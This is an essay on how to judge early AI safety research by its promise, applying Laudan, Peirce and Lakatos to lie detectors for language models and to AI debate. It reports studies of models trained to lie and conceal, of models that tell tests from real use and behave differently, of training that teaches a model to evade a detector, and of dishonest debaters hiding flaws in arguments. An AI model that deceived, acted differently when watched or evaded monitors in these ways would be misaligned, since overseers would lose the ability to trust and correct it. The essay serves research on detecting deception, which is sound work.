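# Judging early AI safety research by its promise rather than its present results

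## Backing a technique is different from believing that it works

AI safety research develops methods for making artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and for checking whether they do. Many of these methods work badly at first, but funders, reviewers and companies have to make decisions about them early, often on the strength of one paper. A good reason to work on an idea may be a poor reason to believe it. Philosophers of science have argued over this distinction since the 1970s, and it helps with these early decisions.

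Suppose a small team has built a detector that catches a small language model's lies 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 20% of its honest answers. The team asks a funder for a year's salaries to improve it. A conference sends the team's paper to a reviewer, who has to judge whether the results hold up. A company that sells a much larger model wants to rely on the detector to catch that model deceiving customers. The funder, the reviewer and the company all have the same results, but they could reasonably reach different verdicts.

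### What the detector does and why its score is hard to read

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its parameters, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, software repeatedly runs the model on examples, scores the output and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the next output scores better. A language model is an AI model that produces text. Its developers know which behaviour they rewarded, but they often cannot tell what the model will do in a situation that training did not cover. Alignment is the match between a model's behaviour, including in those situations, and what its developers intend. A safety technique is a method for achieving alignment or, like a lying detector, for showing whether a model is aligned.

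The usual design is a probe. While a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false. They then fit a formula, in the simplest case a weighted sum, that gives high values for falsehoods and low values for truths. The detector raises an alarm when the value for a new answer passes a threshold they have chosen.

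Such a detector can score well for the wrong reason. In many of the datasets that researchers use to build probes, conversations open with an instruction to be honest or to deceive, so a probe could score well just by recognising the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases where truth is separated from things that usually accompany it. One test gives a model a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that tracks disobedience will flag the 13 as a lie and pass the 11. The other two tests separate truth from what the model is likely to output, and from what a character in the conversation believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of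 the three tests.

The team led by Yoshua Bengio warned in the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026) that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A clean test record from such a model is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

The systems people worry about most do not exist yet, or at least nobody can confidently identify one. This makes it hard to score a deception detector, because researchers need examples they can reliably label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause false beliefs to bring about some outcome. Researchers do have models that play a deceptive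 character on request, or that give wrong answers by something like reflex. Smith and colleagues point out that a stick insect also misleads its predators, but without a plan. A detector that catches this reflexive kind of deception might miss the strategic kind.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 stand-in models to conceal something and deny it under questioning. They count a model as lying when it makes a false statement while believing the opposite. One model treats its user as a woman when it translates into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's sex, but denies having any information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning shows that the denial is false. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Random guessing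 scores 0.50 and the invented detector scores 0.80. Three detectors that use a model's activations or the probabilities of its answers had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell. On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

Even those lower figures may overstate how well the detectors work, because an opponent can adapt. An attacker who learns how a detector works can search for lies it misses. A developer who trains a model until the detector stops flagging it may end up with a model that lies as much as before but evades detection. Cooney and colleagues didn't study this kind of pressure, which they named as an important next step, so the 0.65 comes from models that nobody had trained to beat a detector.

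### Acceptance, pursuit and reliance

The philosopher Larry Laudan set out the distinction between accepting and pursuing a theory in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) to answer a charge of irrationality. Scientists sometimes take up theories that have less evidence behind them than the established ones, or work with two incompatible theories at once. This looks indefensible if taking up a theory means believing it. Laudan answered that scientists take several attitudes towards theories. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, on the evidence now available. To pursue a theory is to spend effort on it, and a person can have good reasons to do that without believing it. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup 2017) says that "to pursue a hypothesis is to work on it", and traces the idea back to at least 1973, when Laudan and the philosopher Philip Quinn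 had apparently arrived at it independently.

*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) takes its first definition of pursuing a hypothesis from a list by Peter Achinstein. Someone who pursues a hypothesis formulates it as precisely as possible, relates it to other hypotheses, applies it to new areas, draws out its consequences and tests them. Achinstein expressly leaves out taking any stand on whether the hypothesis is true, probable, or even more probable than before. For the lying detector, pursuit would mean defining precisely what counts as a lie, comparing the detector with other methods, running it on larger models, and working out what it should do in cases like the bracketed sum before checking what it does.

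Achinstein's own example, in *How to defend a theory without testing it* (1993), is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. In 1913 Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain stable orbits and that an atom gives off light only when an electron jumps between them, which contradicted the accepted theory of electricity and magnetism. In Nyrup's retelling, Bohr did not claim that the model was correct or probable, and he wrote in a letter that he had stopped speculating and needed to wait for experiments. But he did argue in print that his colleagues should work on the model.

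Bohr's model was a theory and the detector is a tool, but Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer show in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that the distinction between backing something and believing that it works applies to both. On their account, it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves a set of goals Z. X can be a theory or a piece of technology, and Y can be a single researcher, a whole community or an interest group. The goals can be purely intellectual or partly practical. Two sensible funders can therefore disagree about whether to back the same detector if one wants to understand how language models represent truth and the other wants fewer harmful products next year.

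Accepting a tool means accepting a particular claim about it. The reviewer of the detector paper might accept that the detector caught 80% of the lies in the team's own test without accepting that it detects lying. Even a narrow claim can be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of a control set. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it the figure fell to 73.2%. Anyone who had accepted the 96% had to give it up. A funder who had paid for more work on probes because of that figure lost part of the case for doing so, but had little reason to stop, since the probe still caught 73.2% with so few false alarms.

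Neither word quite covers what the company wants, so this reference adds a third stance, reliance, which means letting the safety of a real system depend on a technique. This extends Laudan's distinction. Nyrup notes that relying on a model for a practical purpose can reasonably count as one form of acceptance, and in most of science treating it that way does little harm. But in safety work, there is too often good reason to accept a claim about a technique without good reason to rely on the technique. Suppose everyone accepts the detector's figures, and suppose, generously, that they hold for the company's larger model. That model gives 100,000 answers a day and lies in 100 of them. The detector catches 80 lies and misses 20. It also raises 19,980 false alarms on the 99,900 honest answers, so about one alarm in 250 points to a real lie. The detector is therefore close to useless as a sole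 safeguard, even though the claim on which the company would be relying is true.

People can also rely on a technique to different degrees. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" for lie detectors, in which a detector is one auditing tool among many and needs to give only a moderate signal, even of something merely correlated with lying. Under their "strong hope", a detector would support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that it does not believe it has a certain goal, and a safety argument could rest on such a claim. They think the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods but the weak hope is still plausible. The company could perhaps use the invented detector in the weak way, to decide which conversations get a quick second check.

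### Why testing has to be economised

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher and scientist, held that choosing what to investigate is fundamentally an economic problem. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) interprets Peirce's 1879 "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" as an economic model of how to select research projects. In his eighth Lowell Lecture (1903, transcribed by FromThePage), Peirce said that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood" and that checking any one of them takes time, energy and money that could have gone to other ideas.

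Peirce therefore advised researchers to test a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quick one seems a good deal less likely to be true. He distrusted advance judgements of likelihood, which he thought mostly subjective. He could do without them because choosing a hypothesis for testing "commits us to nothing" beyond putting it on the list to be tested. If a man had claimed he could turn lead into gold, though, Peirce would have replied that he hadn't time to make gold. Even then, he added, the long odds would matter only because they made the test a bad use of time.

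In *Economy of Research*, a section of his collected papers, Peirce added a rule for when to stop a study. As researchers learn more about a subject, each further finding is worth less and takes more resources to obtain. They should therefore begin with the study that yields the most value for the resources spent, and continue until starting another would yield at least as much.

In the detector's case, a funder could therefore pay for the bracketed-sum test first. It costs little compared with a year's salaries, and it could show that the 80% score comes from disobedience and has little to do with lying. Work on raising the score from 80% to 83% on the original test would come much later, if at all.

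### Three differences and a test case

Duerr and Fischer first set out three ways in which judging an idea for pursuit differs from judging it for acceptance. They then build on Peirce's economics to treat an idea's promise as a matter of its expected intellectual benefits and costs.

The decision to pursue a technique can rest on looser reasoning than the belief that it works. Analogies, similarities and rules of thumb are poor grounds for accepting anything, but early on there may be nothing better, because further work has yet to design the decisive tests. For example, a funder deciding whether to support work on detectors can give some weight to the thought that a language model probably encodes, somewhere in its activations, whether its current output is honest. Cooney and colleagues call the intuitive case for further work on detectors strong for about this reason. But a reviewer assessing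 a particular detector cannot count that thought as evidence that the detector has found the encoding.

An idea can also merit pursuit for virtues it does not have yet. Philosophers use "virtue" to mean a property that makes a theory good, such as fit with the evidence, explanatory power, simplicity, or fertility, which is the capacity to generate further ideas and predictions. A theory must already have these virtues to be accepted, but a reasonable prospect of them is enough to justify pursuing it. Some virtues whose role in acceptance is disputed, such as fertility and ease of testing, count for a great deal in deciding what to pursue. Duerr and Fischer conclude that the standards for pursuit are lower than those for acceptance in some respects and higher in others. For example, a reviewer can accept a dull, well-confirmed result while a funder declines to support more work on it because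 it is unlikely to lead to anything new.

Finally, a funder can back rival ideas that nobody could consistently believe together, such as that the detector's signal tracks lying and that it only tracks disobedience. Paying a separate team to develop each idea will probably teach the funder more than choosing one in advance.

An idea can be worth working on even when scientists know it is false, as toy models show most clearly. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows, each pointing up or down and influenced by its neighbours. Schelling's model of segregation moves residents around a board according to how many of their neighbours resemble them. Scientists know that neither model accurately describes real magnets or cities, because both grossly distort their subjects on purpose. If an idea deserved work only to the extent that it was likely to be true, neither model would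 deserve any. Yet researchers widely consider both worth exploring. Duerr and Fischer explain that work on an idea can yield benefits, such as a better grasp of a method of calculation, whether or not the idea itself succeeds.

Much early safety work studies simplified or artificial models. The small language model in the invented case is far simpler than the company's product, and the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie were deliberately made that way. This isn't a reason to avoid studying such models, but anyone asking for money to do so has to explain what would carry over to real systems. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that methods developed on simple cases in machine learning have often worked on harder ones, but add that researchers would still need examples of the harder cases to check whether that has happened.

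### The argument that weak results do not settle funding

With these pieces in place the argument can be set down in steps.

1. A grant buys future work on a technique. It does not buy the technique in its present state.
2. Whether that work is worth buying depends on what it is likely to yield, in knowledge or in a better method, compared with its cost and with other uses of the money.
3. Present results are evidence about the likely yield, but the same results are compatible with very different yields.
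4. So weak present results do not, by themselves, settle whether to fund.

Step 1 is nearly a truism. Step 2 is Peirce's economics, and it has met resistance. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that someone who wants true beliefs should pursue the better-supported theory, because working on a doctrine that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. On his view, a researcher has reason to work on the weaker theory only as part of a community that divides its effort among theories. Nyrup seems right to reply that one way to pursue a theory is to test it, and that a reliable test of a false theory delivers a truth, namely that the theory is false. Nyrup adds that if a claim with no chance of being true isn't worth investigating, neither is one with no chance of being false, since in both cases there is nothing left to learn.

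The argument depends mostly on step 3, and the study by Cooney and colleagues helps in judging it. When a prompt told models to lie, two older detectors each had a median score of 0.85, and a new one, which puts a probe on the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", had 0.81. A funder who ranked them by those results would have put the new one last. On models that had been trained to lie, the older detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50 and the new one to 0.65. The scores also fell for different reasons, so the detectors need different repairs. When the researchers used only a prompt, with no special training, to make a model conceal its user's gender, the older detectors still did badly, so that kind of lie was itself a problem for them. The new detector scored 0.85 there, which suggests that the training caused its drop.

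The ranking should not be given too much weight, partly because all 13 models descend from two closely related originals. The new detector also ties with one of the older ones, at 0.75, on a measure that ignores where the alarm threshold is set. This suggests that part of the older detector's collapse came from a badly placed threshold, a fault that more work might fix and that the headline score does not show.

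Weak results can still count heavily against funding when they reveal a limit to how far a technique can improve. Cooney and colleagues put much effort into tuning probes that read a single layer, and on one large model, GLM 5.1, the best detector of that kind reached 0.91. They judged this insufficient for the strong hope and recommended designs that draw on more of the model. The argument here implies that a decision about funding the invented detector should depend on what another year of work would achieve, rather than on its current score. It doesn't show that anyone should fund it.

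### Does the distinction excuse any weak idea?

A sceptical funder may suspect that applicants could use this argument to defend any failed method, since it might always work with one more grant. If poor results never settle the matter, the funder needs to know what would. Paul Feyerabend raised a version of this objection against Imre Lakatos, whose account of progressing and degenerating research programmes was supposed to guide such choices. Feyerabend argued that a declining programme may always be about to recover, so its decline never obliges anyone to leave it.

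Nyrup collects several replies. Alan Musgrave compared the choice to one between two roads around a mountain, one usually clear and the other often blocked. An avalanche could close either road within five minutes, but the traveller still has good reason to prefer the first. Quinn imagined a hunter with an even chance of killing whatever she shoots at. A tiger skin is worth more than a rabbit skin, but a wounded tiger is dangerous, and admitting the danger does not make it sensible for her to hunt tigers. The physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out that he received about fifty preprints a week, along with other would-be science, and could not have given it all a fair hearing even if he had done nothing else. Because effort is scarce, pursuing one idea means neglecting others, and there must be reasons for that neglect as well.

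So the decision to pursue a technique has its own standards, and a proposal can fail them. The detector team would fail if it could name no result that would change anyone's mind, or if researchers could learn the same thing from another project with fewer resources. Cooney and colleagues apply this standard to their own subject when they argue for further work on lie detectors but grant that it is not obviously better than building better test models for auditing in general, which would serve many techniques at once.

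Sceptics have some reason to worry about judging research by its promise, because promise is easier to assert than results. Duerr and Fischer offer no formula for weighing a technique's prospects. They leave that to competent and impartial evaluators, whom they expect to disagree. A persuasive applicant therefore has more scope to sway the decision than if evaluators were judging a table of results. Numerical estimates of promise can reduce that scope somewhat, but they depend on the same kind of judgement.

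### Do people come to believe what they work on?

The other worry is that researchers may find it hard to keep pursuing an idea without coming to believe it. After a year on the detector, the team will have careers, friendships and a reputation tied to it, and the funder will have a decision to defend.

Nyrup takes two historical cases as evidence that scientists can pursue an idea without believing it. The chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius worked extensively on determining atomic weights while publicly laying out the difficulties of atomic theory so that, as he put it, nothing relevant should escape attention. In the late 1980s, physicists tested the idea of a "fifth force", about a hundredth as strong as gravity and reaching around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as conclusively refuted, but some continued the experiments because the apparatus was already running and further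 work could improve their techniques or reveal some other departure from Newton's law.

These examples show that someone can back a technique without believing that it works. They are weak evidence that this is common, because philosophers chose them for illustrating it so well. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) reproduces the closing remark of Peirce's 1879 Note, where he says that his theory assumes an investigator who is after the truth, and that for one who is after personal distinction "the economics of the problem are entirely different".

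Backing a technique and believing that it works therefore still require different reasons, but the objection shows that people may not keep the two separate in practice. This matters most where one organisation makes every decision. In the invented case, the funder, the reviewer and the company are separate, so enthusiasm in one need not spread to the others. A company that pays for a detector, evaluates it with its own staff and then depends on it in its own product lacks that separation. It can drift from "worth a try" to "good enough to ship" without any new evidence.

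Outsiders can help by building tests that the developers did not choose. Von Klinski and colleagues built such tests for the eight older probes. They also designed a new probe, whose training data included added answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three of their tests. That result encourages further work, but it is a weaker reason to accept that the probe works, because the same people made the probe and the tests.

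### What people are disagreeing about

Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that many disputes that seem to be about which theory is currently better are more directly about which is more worth pursuing. His opening case is the reception of Copernicus. Sixteenth-century astronomers agreed on much about his theory. Many admired him for getting rid of the equant, an awkward geometrical device in the older earth-centred models, and they generally saw the clash between a moving earth and Aristotle's physics as a problem. But they disagreed about what to do next. Tycho Brahe and a group of astronomers at Wittenberg used the new techniques in earth-centred systems, while others were drawn to the clash with Aristotle as a research problem and looked for a physics that would suit a moving earth.

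Lichtenstein concedes that scientists' beliefs about the facts influence which theories they work on. An astronomer who was sure that the earth stood still, for example, had less reason to work on Copernicus's system. Lichtenstein's evidence is a handful of case studies from astronomy, geology and biology, so it supports the claim that some scientists work on theories they don't believe more strongly than the claim that many do.

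When people argue about a safety technique, it may help to have each of them predict a specific result. Suppose one reviewer of the detector paper calls the method hopeless because it breaks down when the model plays a role, and another calls it the best lead in years. Both could be asked to predict the detector's score on the company's larger model. If both answer 55%, they agree about how well it works, and their reports to the conference are really advice to the funder about whether to back the method.

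Two groups of researchers who study real detectors also support further work without claiming that today's detectors can establish with high confidence what a model believes. Smith and colleagues think the main bottleneck is the lack of trustworthy test cases, and would put effort there. Cooney and colleagues agree that test cases are a serious problem, and also list new kinds of detector they would like someone to build.

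## How long a young research programme deserves patience

A funder who pays for a year of work on the lying detector will have to decide again when the year ends, probably with a score that has risen but is still too low. At some point the funder has to ask whether a slow start has turned into a dead end. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of the difference, and his critics soon pointed out how hard it is to act on. AI debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides, helps in judging both the account and the criticism, because whether it will work has been an open question since 2018.

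### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, argued that a refutation is not yet a reason to discard a theory. He was replying to Karl Popper, who held that honest scientists say in advance what would make them give up a theory. On a simple reading, this means they should drop it as soon as an observation contradicts it. But scientists kept Newton's theory of gravity, even though Mercury's orbit conflicted with it, until they had Einstein's. The fault may also lie in the theory used to interpret the observation. Lakatos imagines a radio telescope that shows planets in positions the best theory of gravity forbids. Astronomers used a theory of radio optics to work out those positions, so they could blame either theory.

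Lakatos therefore appraised whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the theories in a programme share a hard core of assumptions that researchers decide to protect. Researchers are free to change the auxiliary assumptions around this core, which form a protective belt. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers kept his laws and looked for an unseen body that might be pulling it.

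Someone could defend any theory this way, so Lakatos added a test. A programme is progressive if each new theory makes predictions that neither its predecessor nor any rival makes, and some of them come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's mechanics to work out when and where a comet would return, and decades later it did. A programme is degenerating if its theories predict nothing new, or if their predictions keep failing and its defenders explain the failures afterwards. Lakatos later accepted his co-author Elie Zahar's amendment that a fact everyone already knows can count as a new prediction if nobody designed the hard core to explain it.

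A research programme can also respond to a failure by claiming less, which falls between a confirmed prediction and a repair. In his earlier work on mathematics, Lakatos discussed the rule that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equals two. A cube obeys it (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a picture frame, which has a hole through it, does not. Restricting the rule to solids without holes makes it true, but it then covers less than before, and a mathematician who answers every counterexample this way will end up with a rule that covers very little. A safety researcher who says after a failure that the technique was only ever meant for easier cases is retreating in the same way.

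Lakatos advised leniency towards young programmes. He thought that all theories are "born refuted", so unsolved problems alone do not distinguish a young programme from its established rivals. Researchers may keep the core for a while even if they cannot yet give a testable account of what has gone wrong in the belt. They may even tolerate a contradiction. Lakatos considered it rational for Bohr to continue with his model of the atom although its basic assumptions were inconsistent, provided that he treated the inconsistency as a problem to solve later. A programme can also decline and recover, so an appraisal of its present health is never final.

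Lakatos was much harder on programmes whose researchers solve only problems that they themselves created on the way to the original one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. This raised sub-problems, some of which he solved, and the unsolved ones raised further sub-problems. By Lakatos's account, Carnap ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each paper solved something, so the work looked healthy to the people doing it. Lakatos did not object to a change of problem as such, since the new problem may turn out to be more important than the old one.

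### Feyerabend's dilemma

Feyerabend's point that a declining programme may always recover creates a dilemma for funders who want to apply Lakatos's distinction. If they withdraw their money once a programme has been degenerating for a set time, they will end some programmes that would have recovered. Lakatos had criticised Popper for this kind of mistake, condemning good science by too strict a rule. If there is no time limit, researchers can carry on with a degenerating programme for as long as they like, and the label makes no difference to what anyone does. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest them.

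One of Lakatos's own appraisals shows that giving up on a programme too early is a real danger. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, examined two programmes for explaining differences between groups in tested intelligence. Urbach judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large gains in test scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The environmental programme had taken the lead after 13 years, so a funder who acted on the appraisal in 1974 would have cut off the wrong programme.

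Lakatos replied that philosophers can appraise a programme, but it is not their job to tell scientists or grant-giving agencies what to do about it. In his view, people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they openly admit that it has made no new predictions or that its predictions have failed.

A funder has to decide whether to keep supporting a research programme, even if a philosopher may be satisfied with appraising it. When a grant runs out, doing nothing is also a decision, because the researchers have to find other jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos saw successive drafts of Feyerabend's argument during the last six years of his life, and that his surviving letters contain no answer to it, only jokes and threats. The entry treats the problem as still open.

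The demand for honesty is still worth keeping. A funder can ask every applicant for a list of what the programme has predicted and what happened, and can treat a missing or flattering list as a bad sign. The dilemma also assumes that the appraisal alone must settle the decision. If costs count too, as Peirce thought they should, a funder might reasonably keep paying two people, but not fifty, to work on a degenerating programme that has no rivals. The funder would still need a way to decide when to reappraise the programme.

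### Milestones agreed in advance

A milestone is a result that researchers commit to reaching by a set date, with an agreement about what happens if they miss it. It applies to funding Popper's demand that scientists say in advance what would refute their theory. The detector team might predict that within a year its detector will reach a balanced accuracy of 70% on models that someone else has trained to lie, five points above the best median that Cooney and colleagues found. If the detector fell short, the funder would stop paying for that design.

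An agreement like this avoids part of Feyerabend's dilemma. Unlike Lakatos's appraisals, it has consequences, and it does less damage than a general time limit because it ends only one grant for one version of the protective belt and leaves others free to take up the core. The researchers, who know most about how long the work should take, have accepted the date as fair. Some programmes that would have recovered will still lose their funding, but the funder has at least chosen how much of that risk to accept.

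Lakatos's radio telescope suggests that a team could blame the test for a failure. If the detector misses 70%, the team may say that the test models were not really lying, and it may be right. The agreement should therefore cover the test as well, for example by having both sides inspect the test models before anyone runs the detector on them. Researchers also have an incentive to propose milestones they are sure to reach, and a programme like Carnap's could reach one every year. At least one milestone should therefore concern the problem that made the programme worth funding. A team may also miss every milestone but find something better that nobody thought to specify, which is a reason to let the funder waive the agreed consequence, but only with a written explanation.

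### Speed of progress and adjustable support

Laudan offered a simpler measure, judging whether a programme is worth pursuing by how fast it has recently been solving problems. A new theory may have solved far fewer problems in total than an old one and still deserve work because it is catching up quickly.

Duerr and Fischer object that the rate of progress depends on how many people are doing the work. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, developed quickly from 1915 into the 1920s. It stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, while most physicists worked on more fashionable subjects. In the mid to late 1950s researchers returned to it and results followed. During those thirty years of stagnation, anyone who thought a theory had to be progressing quickly to be worth pursuing would have rejected general relativity.

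Counting results per researcher, or per pound spent, helps but does not settle whether a programme deserves more patience, because people may have left the field for good reasons. A handful of researchers also produce too few results for a rate to mean much. And progress may depend on something the programme's members cannot supply, such as a better instrument. A funder who sees a low rate should look for its cause before judging the programme by it.

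Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, would give up the single verdict. They argue that a project deserves pursuit if it responds to new experiments, to other models under development and to changes in how people use its results. They distinguish a project's viability, which assessors track by comparing it with stable practices, from its promise, which depends on where those practices seem to be heading. Support would then rise and fall with these assessments. They recommend that philosophers of science work inside projects to make them. That recommendation favours philosophers of science, but the case for adjustable support doesn't depend on who does the assessing. The main danger of adjustable support is that a funder who can always reduce it slightly may never end it. Milestones can guard against this if they set the points at which support has to change.

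### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. In the basic version:

1. One AI system, Alice, answers a question.
2. A second system of equal ability, Bob, argues that the answer is wrong.
3. They take turns. Each can pick out the weakest part of the other's last argument, so the dispute narrows to smaller and smaller claims.
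4. A human or a weaker AI model reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner. If honest arguments tend to win, the systems learn to argue honestly.

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of debate research is the claim that competition makes truth easier to recognise, so that a judge who could not check an answer alone can do so with the help of two opposing debaters. The protective belt, which researchers can revise without giving up that claim, includes the number of rounds, what the judge may see, how the debaters divide up a question and how much they may write.

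The proposal came with a theorem, which *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) sets out before criticising its use. Suppose the question is whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. The judge may be unable to find a solution but can easily check one, so a single adviser can prove a "yes" by presenting it. The adviser has nothing to present for a "no", but an opponent helps because it can produce a solution if one exists.

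Longer debates extend the idea. Write v for the judge's final check, x for the question, y for Alice's answer and c₁, c₂ and so on for the arguments. Alice can be sure of winning if

∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ ∀c₄ … v(x, y, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, …) = true,

which means that she has an opening argument such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further argument such that, whatever he replies to that, and so on, the judge ends up finding for her. For the right kind of question, this holds exactly when her answer is correct. The judge can only carry out checks whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the number of rounds may grow in the same way, the questions that such a judge can settle are exactly those in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe that many of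 them are far beyond what the judge could solve alone.

The theorem assumes perfect play, with debaters who have unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check. It therefore gave the programme a bold prediction, that a weak judge can supervise much stronger systems, but did not confirm it. The same 2018 paper reported a small first confirmation, in which debaters revealed information about images to a judge with limited access to them, and the judge classified the images more accurately as a result. A lenient assessor would count this as a new prediction that came true, but a stricter one would say it showed only that the game can be played, since the images had little in common with the questions that make supervision hard.

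*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends the theory to the judge's workload, measured by the smallest number of bits of the transcript that the judge has to inspect. Its main result is that this number can be very small even for complex questions, which matters because human attention is limited. This is new theory, but it still assumes perfect play.

### Obfuscated arguments: a retreat and two repairs

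In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win. The debater breaks a false claim into many sub-claims, only one of which is false, and chooses them so that neither side can work out which one it is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these sub-claims is false. Bob can run a fast test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows Alice is wrong. But to identify the false sub-claim he would have to find the factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

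This was a serious anomaly. The theorem still held, since a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor, but no real AI system has unlimited computing power. The first response was a retreat. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, which works for debaters with limited computing power but covers a smaller class of problems.

In 2025 the three of them proposed prover-estimator debate as a repair. Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into sub-claims. Bob, now the estimator, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then has to challenge those probabilities, and she has no good way to do so if she has hidden the flaw so well that she cannot find it either. The repair is partial and applies only to problems with a stable decomposition, meaning that tiny errors about the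 sub-claims do not change the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) made the stability condition part of the rules of debate. In its example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the published literature supports it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support it. If the assumption is unsupported, at most half of them do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of the total. Bob can check one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of catching a lie. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single false one would overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check them all. The new protocol allows him to object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

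The gain grows with the depth of the argument. If each claim divides into 99 sub-claims and the debate goes three levels down, the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each level, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 300 runs would catch one 99% of the time.

Li and colleagues also strengthened the guarantee. Prover-estimator debate ensures honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what Alice does. Under the new protocol, honest play is the best strategy for each side on every question, whatever the other does. But the protocol covers the same class of problems as its predecessor, and Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better as long as the theory treats human judgement as a black box that only returns verdicts.

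Obfuscated arguments arise because debate breaks questions into parts. The 2025 protocol dealt with them, and the 2026 protocol improves on it. Under Lakatos's test, the theorists still seem to be working on their original problem, because any method that checks a long argument piece by piece is likely to meet hidden flaws of this kind. A strict assessor could say that they are now solving problems of their own making, since the 2026 protocol repairs an earlier repair, which recalls Carnap. The proof of a limit also helps funders directly, because it implies that another protocol of the same type would not be worth much and that further progress requires a richer account of how people judge.

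### What happened when real judges watched debates

Debate did badly in early tests with people. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and others had human debaters argue over questions about long passages, and short debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 Julian Michael and others compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. The debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate did better than consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when the language model GPT-4 debated.

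In 2024, Akbir Khan and others kept the hidden passage but used language models as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. The second finding confirmed a new prediction, which is the kind of result Lakatos prized. The core of the debate programme implies that persuasiveness helps the honest side more, although one might well expect more persuasive debaters to mislead the judge more often.

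The prediction came true in a setting that favours debate, though, because a judge who cannot see the text gains a lot from anyone who quotes it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. In the situation that worries safety researchers, the judge may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

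Zachary Kenton and others tested something closer to this in the same year, with weaker models judging stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images. Where the debaters had no hidden information, debate still tended to beat consultancy, by smaller margins, but it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. The prediction failed, at least in part. A supporter who concluded that debate is only for cases with hidden evidence would be retreating. A supporter could instead reply that a judge almost as good as the debaters has little to gain from them, which can be tested.

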